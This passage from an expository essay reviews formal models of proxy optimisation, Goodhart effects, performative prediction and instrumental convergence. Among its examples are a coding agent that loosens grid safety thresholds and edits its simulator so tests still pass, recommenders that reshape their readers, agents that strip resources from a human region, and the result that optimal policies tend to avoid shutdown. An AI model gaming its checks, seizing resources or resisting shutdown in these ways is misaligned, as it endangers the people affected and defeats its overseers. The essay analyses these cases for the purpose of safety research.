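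Another of Neth's examples makes the size of the harm easy to calculate. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, with the resource constraint

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the proxy is x alone. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the agent stops at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness rises only to about 4.32 and true utility drops to about −96. The agent gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because losing beauty does not lower the proxy, however much is lost.

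Diminishing returns make this kind of result likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, their condition holds if each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources as it grows. Many real goods plausibly work this way.

In the paper's recommendation system example, however, the harm is limited. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being down to −5 would use as many resources as raising it to 5. The system gains nothing by going below zero, and true utility stops falling at 14.1 however low the lower bounds are. Below zero, the sum of squares breaks the model's assumption that C rises with every attribute.

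### Neth's alternative

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition to look for, partly because it is too weak to imply that anyone will be worse off. In the happiness and beauty example, compactness holds wherever the agent starts. If beauty cannot fall below zero, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 when the agent starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 when it starts at (2, 2). The theorem guarantees harm only when the lower bounds are low enough, and in a real case they may not be.

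Even from the second start, (2, 2), the agent ends with less true utility than it could have had. The world has resources to spare, so the agent can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings true utility to 6. It then gives up both units of beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness. Stopping the agent halfway would have kept most of the gain.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose that there is a limit to how bad things can get, and choose a u below that limit. Every state then has a utility of at least u, so the set in question contains everything that satisfies the resource constraint. That set stretches to infinity, since attributes can fall forever without using up resources, and it is therefore not compact. Neth shows how little has to change for this to happen. If true utility is

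1/(1 + e^(−(x + y)))

instead of x + y, it always lies between 0 and 1, but it ranks every state in the same order. People want the same things as before and the agent does the same damage, yet the condition no longer holds.

This is a good objection to compactness as a general account of why proxies fail, but it does not show that Theorem 2 is wrong. The theorem concerns unlimited losses, which are impossible if utility has a minimum. However, a limited loss can still hurt a principal badly, so a useful condition should cover limited losses too.

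Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Theorem 1 then implies that an agent maximising the proxy cannot end in a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the current state. The agent then eventually makes things worse than they were when it started.

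Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, since the best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. Only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because a world without beauty can reach a true utility of at most 4.25, which is less than the 6 at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at the other starting point. Neither condition depends on how people assign numbers to their preferences, because Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best and Actual Balance requires only a ranking.

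Neth also measures the loss in two ways. Compared with the best feasible state, maximising the proxy loses about 2.40 here, so it would be worth giving up as much as that in utility to work out and maximise true utility instead. Compared with the starting point, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end up at their lower bounds, and Actual Balance adds that such a state is worse than the present. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it holds in a particular case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant. If not, and if today's papers have some significance, the department should expect to end up worse off if it maximises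 the count for long enough. A department whose papers already have almost no significance might gain, like the agent that started at (2, 2).

All of these results describe where the agent ends up if nobody stops it or changes the proxy, but not how long it takes to get there. They also assume that the agent can reach any feasible state. One referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected, in a report published by NeurIPS, that no existing system had such general abilities. Neth points out that the agent's lack of control might keep omitted attributes from reaching their lower bounds, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

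### Proxies that include everything but contain errors

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied an agent whose values leave nothing out and are almost right. In their model, people assign each state of the world a value f, and training gives the agent a value function g that passes some test of similarity to f. The agent then optimises the world for g with increasing power. The paper calls g catastrophic if the expected value to people falls to the lowest possible level as that power grows without limit, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

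The first test allows g and f to disagree on at most a fraction β of a finite number of states. If people consider no state perfect, meaning that f is always below 1, a proxy g can be catastrophic while disagreeing with f on only one state. Such a proxy can pass the test whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns, and 0 to the setting in which both turn and crash. The agent gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. One kind of optimiser in the model chooses each state with a probability proportional to e^(kg), where g is the value the agent gives that state and k is the optimiser's power. At k = 0, it picks all four settings equally often.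 At k = 10 it chooses the crash about 70% of the time, and at k = 50 over 99% of the time. Twenty switches would have about a million settings, so an agent could agree with people on the value of about 99.9999% of them and still aim for a crash.

Perfect states make it harder for a proxy to be catastrophic. If people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other state. Otherwise the agent might settle on a state that people also consider perfect.

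The second test uses a continuous world, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. A proxy g passes if, when the designers sample states at random, it differs from f by more than a tolerance α with probability below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. One example matches f almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the state people like least. Random samples will hardly ever land on the spike, but a powerful maximiser will find it.

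Both tests limit how often the proxy is wrong, but not how wrong it can be. A stricter guarantee, that g is within ε of f in every state, would remove the danger. The agent's favourite state scores at least as high on g as the people's favourite, and each score is off by at most ε, so the agent's choice can be at most 2ε worse for people than the best possible state. But nobody can check every state, and a proxy that looks accurate in a million samples could still be far too high in a state that wasn't sampled.

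The results also show that certain proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. It would be odd for training to create a spike exactly at the worst state by accident. Estimating the danger requires knowing how probable each proxy is. Assuming that training favours simple functions does not settle this, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function. Cross and colleagues note that a suitable choice of language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes. Their theorems therefore show that passing such a test does not guarantee safety, but not how often an agent that passes would be dangerous.

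Their third version defines the proxy over attributes again. The proxy now includes every attribute people care about and rises with each one, but it may trade them off differently than people would. Any state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise without another falling, maximises some proxy of this kind, however little people value that state. For example, a restaurant's agent could have a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many terrible meals as it can.

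For happiness and beauty, the worst points on the frontier have a true utility of about 4.25, the same as when the proxy omits beauty. But a proxy leads to those points only if its weights are very lopsided. An agent that maximises x + wy abandons beauty completely only when w is below 1/19. If w is 1/3, a third of the correct weight, the agent chooses about 3.91 of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, which gives a true utility of 6.23, close to the best possible 6.64. When returns diminish, including an attribute with roughly the right weight can prevent most of the loss.

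### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify in advance to make a proxy safe. Their argument uses two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what the designer wants. An untrained robot that just falls over, for example, is useless but leaves the world as it was, so V₀ is reasonably high. The second, V̄, is the best expected result of fully optimising a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect V̄ to be far lower, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

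Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach V†. The minimum is

D/p.

Here p measures how reachable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these chances is p. D measures how far V† is above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. (Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of pursuing the arbitrary goal.)

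The designer has to fix the proxy before the agent discovers which outcomes are possible. Any one good outcome will probably turn out to be unreachable, so the designer has to list roughly 1/p good outcomes to include a reachable one, where p is the probability that a given good outcome is reachable.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. The designers reward it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a major blackout increases. Designers can close any particular loophole once they know about it, but there are too many to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues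 suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes of data and that the list might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound is not always so large. If an arbitrary goal scores 0.01 on the theorem's measure, V̄ + σ̄/2, and V† is 0.5, then D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a designer could easily provide. D alone would reach a terabyte only if the arbitrary goal's score began with nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Good outcomes might be that rare if every detail of a terabyte of records mattered, but most details in a grid's logs don't matter to anyone.

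Such details matter in the theorem because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If you learn that one outcome is good, you learn nothing about another that differs from it by a single log entry. Real preferences are not like this, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a version that groups outcomes into classes, where all the outcomes in a class are equally good and only different classes are independent. In this version, p is the chance of reaching the most reachable class. They argue that p may be just as small as before, assuming that similar outcomes are about equally reachable, so that if one member of a class is out of reach, the others are too.

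That assumption is hard to accept for broad classes. An agent may be unable to reproduce one exact record of a day's electricity supply, but it can probably bring about some day on which the lights stay on. If it could reach even one class half the time, the minimum in the example would drop from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than five. A safe proxy might need more bits than the minimum, but a minimum this low no longer shows that the designer's task is impossible.

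The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are reachable doesn't help identify which are good. In practice, the present state of the world is easy to maintain, and people have arranged much of it to suit themselves. Designers can therefore easily describe many acceptable outcomes. In the same model, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than V₀, even with a proxy that contains little information.

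There is some evidence that the independence assumption is a reasonable simplification for chatbots. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a similar model in which each possible response has its own independent reward. The designer trains a proxy on M comparisons between pairs of responses, then lets the chatbot's behaviour move a distance K from where it began. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

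√min(log M, K).

Tests of the formula used a large language model in place of human judges and smaller models trained to predict its preferences, with up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that once the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement requires raising that number to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

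But independent rewards are not enough to produce a catastrophe, and none occurs in that model. A response chosen for reasons unrelated to its true reward is only average, so an agent that optimises a worthless proxy does no worse than before. Marklund and colleagues get a catastrophe because they also assume a large gap between V₀ and V̄. That assumption is plausible for an agent powerful enough to rearrange the world, but much less so for one that only chooses between answers to a question.

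### When the proxy needs what it leaves out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the omitted attributes compete with the proxy for resources and never support it, because the model assumes that C rises with every attribute. Reducing users' well-being therefore always leaves more room for advertising revenue. Another NeurIPS referee remarked that the results relied heavily on such assumptions. On a real site, miserable users may leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. The other models do not explicitly represent omitted attributes that support the proxy either.

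In an invented example, a workshop divides ten units of labour between effort, e, and upkeep of its surroundings, m. Its output is em/10, so it needs both. The people who live nearby value the output, and also the upkeep for its own sake at 0.5 per unit, so the total value to them is em/10 + 0.5m.

| Upkeep (m) | Output | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
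| 7.5 | 1.875 | 5.625 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

An agent that maximises output chooses m = 5, although Theorem 1 would imply that upkeep falls to zero because the proxy omits it. The proof fails here because it assumes the agent can always reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise its score. The agent can do this while m is above 5, but below 5 each further cut in upkeep lowers output by more than the extra effort raises it.

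Whether this agent harms people depends on the initial level of upkeep, m. If the surroundings are run down, with m at 2, the agent raises m to 5 and nearly doubles total value, although its objective gives no weight to the surroundings in themselves. If people have already set m at their preferred level of 7.5, the agent cuts it to 5. Output then rises by a third, but total value falls from 5.625 to 5.0.

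The loss grows with how much people value the surroundings apart from what the surroundings produce. If each unit of upkeep is worth w to them, where w is at most 1, they would choose m = 5 + 5w, and maximising output instead leaves them worse off by 2.5w². This loss is only 0.025 at w = 0.1, but it reaches 2.5 at w = 1, where people would rather have no output than lose any upkeep.

The output maximiser maintains its surroundings only as much as output requires, and that amount can change. If new tools made output depend mainly on effort, so that it equalled e^0.9 × m^0.1, the agent would choose only one unit of upkeep. If output did not depend on upkeep at all, Theorem 1 would apply again and upkeep would fall to zero. The example also assumes that upkeep raises output immediately. If the benefits came years later, an impatient agent might let its surroundings decline even though it needed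 them, as the fishery's owner did at a discount rate of 12%.

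## Theory: when acting on a measure changes what it measures

In the workshop example, a unit of output was worth the same however hard the agent worked to produce it. Many measures have a less stable link to value, because acting on them changes the people or natural systems that made them informative. This is one of several ways a Goodhart effect can arise.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms. The simplest, the regressional variant, comes from noise. Suppose a company hires whoever scores highest on a test, and scores vary as much with luck as with ability. An applicant who scores 30 points above average is typically only about 15 points above average in ability, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as able.

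In the extremal variant, pursuing a high score leads to a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Near the ground, wind usually gets stronger with height, so a wind turbine builder might use height as a proxy for wind speed. That relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so the rule gives the wrong answer there.

In the causal variant, the agent's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A builder who fills a windy plain with turbines slows the wind, so earlier wind readings no longer predict how much power a turbine there will produce. This can happen even if the builder understands the physics perfectly.

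The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal effects can occur in an environment that doesn't change. The company and the height-seeking builder only choose among options that already exist, and the wind above the boundary layer was the same before the builder acted. The turbines and the cobra reward, by contrast, changed their environment.

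Even then, the change need not damage anything that people value. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant includes a teacher who alters pupils' marks, which makes the marks useless as a guide but leaves the pupils knowing as much as before. Conversely, the fishery's owner destroyed the stock at a discount rate of 12% without any Goodhart effect, because the owner wanted money and the measure counted it correctly throughout. Spoiling a measure and eroding the environment are therefore separate effects, and an agent can cause either one alone or, like the turbine builder, both.

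The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant is not a Goodhart effect at all. Using an imperfect test of ability for hiring does not make it a worse guide among high scorers, and the top scorer is still the best choice. This seems right if a Goodhart effect means that a relationship collapses under pressure. The essay also finds the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that the paper had already said this category needed more work. He added that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

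### How a proxy can help and then hurt in a fixed world

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why pursuing a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads.

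Any way of behaving in such a process can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens at the faces. Suppose a robot cleans a hall x times a day and a kitchen y times. Its owners value both equally, so the true reward is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. The robot's battery limits it to

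2x + y ≤ 6.

The robot starts with x = 1 and y = 2 and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it has battery to spare, so it cleans the hall twice and the kitchen as often as before. The true reward rises from 3 to 4. The robot has now reached the limit of its battery, and each further visit to the hall means two fewer visits to the kitchen. It ends with x = 3 and y = 0, and the true reward falls back to 3.

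If the limit were x + 2y ≤ 6, each extra visit to the hall would replace only half a visit to the kitchen. The robot would end with x = 6 and y = 0, and the true reward would rise all the way to 6.

The difference comes from the angle at which the robot meets the limit. Once it reaches a limit, the true reward can start to fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that limit. Here the proxy and the true reward are 45° apart, and the perpendiculars to the first and second limits are 27° and 63° from the proxy, so the true reward can start to fall at the first limit but not at the second. In a process with many states, the agent meets one limit after another. Each step raises the proxy by less than the one before, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

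Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls in generated grids, cliff-edge walks, branching trees and random processes. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases as the agent optimised the proxy harder. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so we cannot infer from this figure how often real proxies fail, but it does show that the pattern is common but not inevitable.

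The drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent was more patient. Patience protected the stock in the fishery because the owner's measure depended on the stock, whereas here the agent was pursuing a mistaken proxy.

The rules of these environments are fixed, so an action has the same chance of leading to each state however often the agent takes it, and nothing in the grids runs out. (Fixed rules can still describe erosion if the state includes a stock, as in the fishery model.) The proxies in these experiments failed without any erosion, because the agent chose different behaviour.

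### When the data depend on the model

The robot's limits did not change while it learned, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that an AI system can change the data it learns from, so the best course of action shifts as the system searches for it. They leave this effect out of their own argument for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI because they consider the research on it too preliminary.

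The simplest version of the theory is quite well developed, however. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. If it predicts a high risk, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. They write θ for a model's adjustable settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once the model is in use. The model's expected error on those cases is its performative risk,

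PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on a single case, z. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the facts that they have to match.

A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining it on that data would change nothing. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

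These can be different models. Suppose a lender to struggling firms forecasts that a share q of them will default, and that the share that actually defaults is

p = 0.45 + 0.3q,

because a gloomier forecast means higher interest rates. (This is a one-group version of an example that Perdomo and colleagues give.) The lender wants to minimise its average squared error, which is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

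The first term is the uncertainty about which firms will default, which is greatest when half of them do. The second term is the error in the overall share of firms that default.

| Forecast (q) | Share that defaults (p) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |

A lender that starts with a forecast of 50% finds that 60% of firms default. It raises the forecast to 60%, finds that 63% default, and continues until the forecast and the outcome agree at 64.3%, the stable point. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though it overstates the share of defaults, because a higher forecast pushes more firms into default. This makes each firm's outcome easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error in the overall share.

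The lender that allows for its own influence therefore has a lower error than the one that only retrains, but it causes about three more defaults per hundred firms. With safer borrowers, allowing for influence can reduce defaults instead. If p = 0.1 + 0.2q, the stable forecast is 12.5%, while the optimal forecast is zero, which lowers defaults to 10%. In both cases the optimal forecast moves borrowers towards whichever outcome is easier to predict.

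Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their proof requires the sensitivity of the data, ε, to be below γ/β, where γ is a minimum for how strongly the loss function curves and β is a maximum for how quickly its slope changes. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so with each retraining the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

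*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends people leaving a concert down the fastest route, which then becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. The drivers are not trying to manipulate the forecast, so Kehrenberg and colleagues reject the idea that performative prediction is Goodhart's law under a new name.

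The basic theory covers environments that react to a model, but not lasting damage to them. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it assumes the environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. If the lender returns to a forecast of 50%, the default rate returns to 60% at once. But a depleted fish stock would take years to recover, and an extinct one never would. Later versions of the theory include memory and can represent such damage.

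### Learners that change their own inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the data they later receive. They call this change in the data *auto-induced distributional shift* and stress that it can be good. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions should make the collisions it predicts less likely.

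Problems arise when a system can improve its score by changing its inputs in ways its designers don't want. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable. For instance, it can drive away readers whose tastes are hardest to guess, which raises its accuracy even if the audience shrinks.

Whether a program finds this second method depends on both its objective and how it learns. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agents' objective included only the current round's reward, so they should have defected, and with a standard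 learning method they almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of these agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated. Each still learned only from its current reward, but the copying favoured agents whose earlier moves had set up good rewards later. The change in training method had revealed a previously hidden incentive.

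In a simulated news site, the same copying made recommenders accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Copying sped up the change in interests only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones changed their readers less with copying than without it. The simulation suggests that selection among competing models can speed up changes in readers, but it cannot show how much real recommenders change them, because its designers built in the assumption that recommendations do so.

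Hiding the incentive offers limited protection. If a recommender cannot detect the benefit of changing its readers, it has no incentive to change them, but it also has no incentive to leave them as they are, so it may still change them by accident.

### Why people stop doing what an agent exploits

Performative prediction assumes that people's responses vary smoothly with the model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) observes that it does not derive those responses from what people want. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) do account for people's motives in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They call AI *solipsistic* when its designers treat the world as if it will not react to the AI.

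In one thought experiment, three competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants overbook in response. On a Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get a meal, although every system has pursued its objective flawlessly.

Trivedi and colleagues call the underlying problem the *self-undermining property*. Let J_train be a policy's performance on past data and J_deploy its performance once other people have adapted to it. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, the policy is self-undermining when

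∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0.

Each gradient points in the direction in which that kind of performance improves fastest. A negative product means the two directions are more than 90° apart, so a small step in the direction that most improves results on past data worsens results in use.

Trivedi and colleagues list four conditions that produce this property when people's responses are large enough:

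- Other people respond to the policy in their own best interest.
- Their responses vary smoothly with the policy.
- If they did not respond, a step that improved performance on past data would also improve performance in use.
- Their responses harm the agent.

The proof uses the chain rule to split the change in J_deploy into a direct effect, which is positive, and an effect through other people's responses, which is negative. If the responses are large enough, the total change is negative.

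Suppose a shop has 100 loyal customers who, according to its records, never compare prices. It adds a monthly surcharge of θ dollars to their bills. If they all stayed, the surcharge would bring in 100θ dollars. In fact, ten customers leave for every dollar added, so it brings in

θ(100 − 10θ).

Up to $5, raising the surcharge increases both figures. Above $5, income predicted from the old records keeps rising, but the shop's real income falls. Customers had no need to compare prices while loyalty cost them nothing. The surcharge gave them a reason to, which grew stronger as the surcharge rose.

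A shop that kept retraining might not notice its mistake. At each step it would count the remaining customers, assume they would all stay, and raise the surcharge again, until it reached $10 and had no customers left. A shop that stopped at $5 would earn $250 a month.

The proof sketch adds little to the argument, because its conditions assume most of the result. If people's responses harm the agent by more than it gains directly, the agent must lose. How large the responses are in a particular market is an empirical question. The fourth condition, as worded, also requires the responses to be harmful, and the proof needs this, but the formula omits the direction in which people change their behaviour. Drivers, for example, may respond strongly to a collision warning in a way that helps the system achieve its purpose.

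The property is also local, meaning it describes only the next small step, so a self-undermining policy can still leave an agent much better off than no policy. A $6 surcharge is too high, but it still earns the shop $240 a month, compared with nothing before the surcharge began.

### Agents that anticipate the response

An agent that understood how people would respond could follow the gradient of J_deploy instead of J_train. The shop would then stop at $5. Perdomo and colleagues show that this foresight has a counterpart in game theory. When people alter their records to get a better decision from a bank, the bank's performatively optimal model is its best strategy in a *Stackelberg game*, where one player moves first and knows that the others will respond.

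Kim and Perdomo (2022) prove in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that a single predictor can sometimes provide the best decision rule for each of many competing objectives. Their result covers a restricted case in which predictions affect outcomes, as when a school offers extra help to pupils predicted to be at risk, which can change whether they graduate.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that prediction can solve this problem in general. A powerful new system creates situations that past data do not cover. People may react to its predictions, and if other learning systems try to predict what it will do, it has to predict their predictions too. Any real calculation must stop this regress at some point. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on the patterns they find.

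These difficulties are most serious when several capable agents try to outguess one another. The shop's position is easier, since its customers respond to the price they pay and not to theories about how the shop sets it. The shop also doesn't need a detailed model of each customer, because it can raise the surcharge slightly, count how many people leave, and stop when its income stops rising.

Trial and error works badly if responses are slow or hard to reverse. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who rely on AI to read scans and gradually lose the ability to read them alone. By the time a hospital discovers the problem, it may have too few skilled doctors left to catch the AI's mistakes. Finding a performatively optimal model can also require wide exploration. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that you can check a model's stability from the data it produces, but to confirm that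 it is optimal you have to compare it with every alternative on the data that each would produce. Without a good simulation, making that comparison involves trying bad models on real people.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if it imposed decisions that people could not challenge. That is a reason to object to such a system, but it does not show that the system would fail by its own measure, because a perfect predictor would also predict any resistance to its decisions.

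Like the agent in the workshop, a shop with perfect foresight would look after its customers only as far as its measure required. It would still drive away half of them, because 50 customers paying $5 each would bring in the most money.

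## Theory: what optimisers take from their surroundings and what they keep

The shop in the last example could only change its price. With more freedom, it might also buy its rivals or rent a warehouse, purely to make money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would, by default, have similar reasons to gather resources, keep themselves running and protect their current goals. Bostrom's 2012 prediction about resources is part of a similar general claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things help with so many final goals that many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them.

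Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the whole planet into computers to help it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls such behaviour "instrumental actions" and objects to the words "drives" and "goals". His term suits the argument better because the machine only has to calculate that acquiring things would help, without having any urge to acquire them.

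### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the world into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Actions can use resources, such as energy or machines, and can produce new ones for the agent to spend anywhere. Only the final state of the world matters to the agent, and its utility is a sum over the regions:

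U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later collect more than that. Suppose an agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without taking anything from region i. Every optimal plan takes something from region i if a cheap lunch there borrows only what the agent's plan for the other regions leaves unused and supplies resources that let the agent get more than u from those regions.

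The result follows because any plan that leaves region i alone gets at most u from the rest of the world, while a plan that includes the cheap lunch gets more and loses no utility from what happens in region i. The result also holds for an agent that cares slightly about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes something from the region whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ.

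Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its objective is to maximise the number of 1s outside the region where people live.

Suppose there are three regions of four cells each, and every cell starts at 0. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn four of the other eight cells to turn the remaining four into 1s. If it burns the human region first, it can finish with six 1s. An agent that also valued an untouched human region at 1 would still burn it, but one that valued it at 3 would leave it alone.

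The theorem is weaker than the example suggests, since "taking something" could mean putting up one solar panel in a desert. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region bare because burnt cells never recover and unburnt cells produce nothing, so leaving a cell intact provides no extra resources later, unlike leaving a fish in the sea to breed.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. They answer that the Earth's resources still have value even if supplies elsewhere are richer. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about another 100 million joules on average. An indifferent agent would leave this energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than it yielded. But in the model, a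 machine can work in only one region at a time. If the agent has few machines and each can gather more in the asteroid belt, it has none to spare for the Earth. The theorem then does not apply, and the agent could leave the Earth alone, at least until it had built more machines.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* which behaviour would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. A later paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the highest score in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so staying alive is best for twice as many goals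 as dying.

Turner and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The theorem applies when one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to many others, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

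The theorem assumes that the world is finite and that the agent can observe it completely and behaves optimally. It also requires the outcomes in the two sets to share no states with any other outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3.

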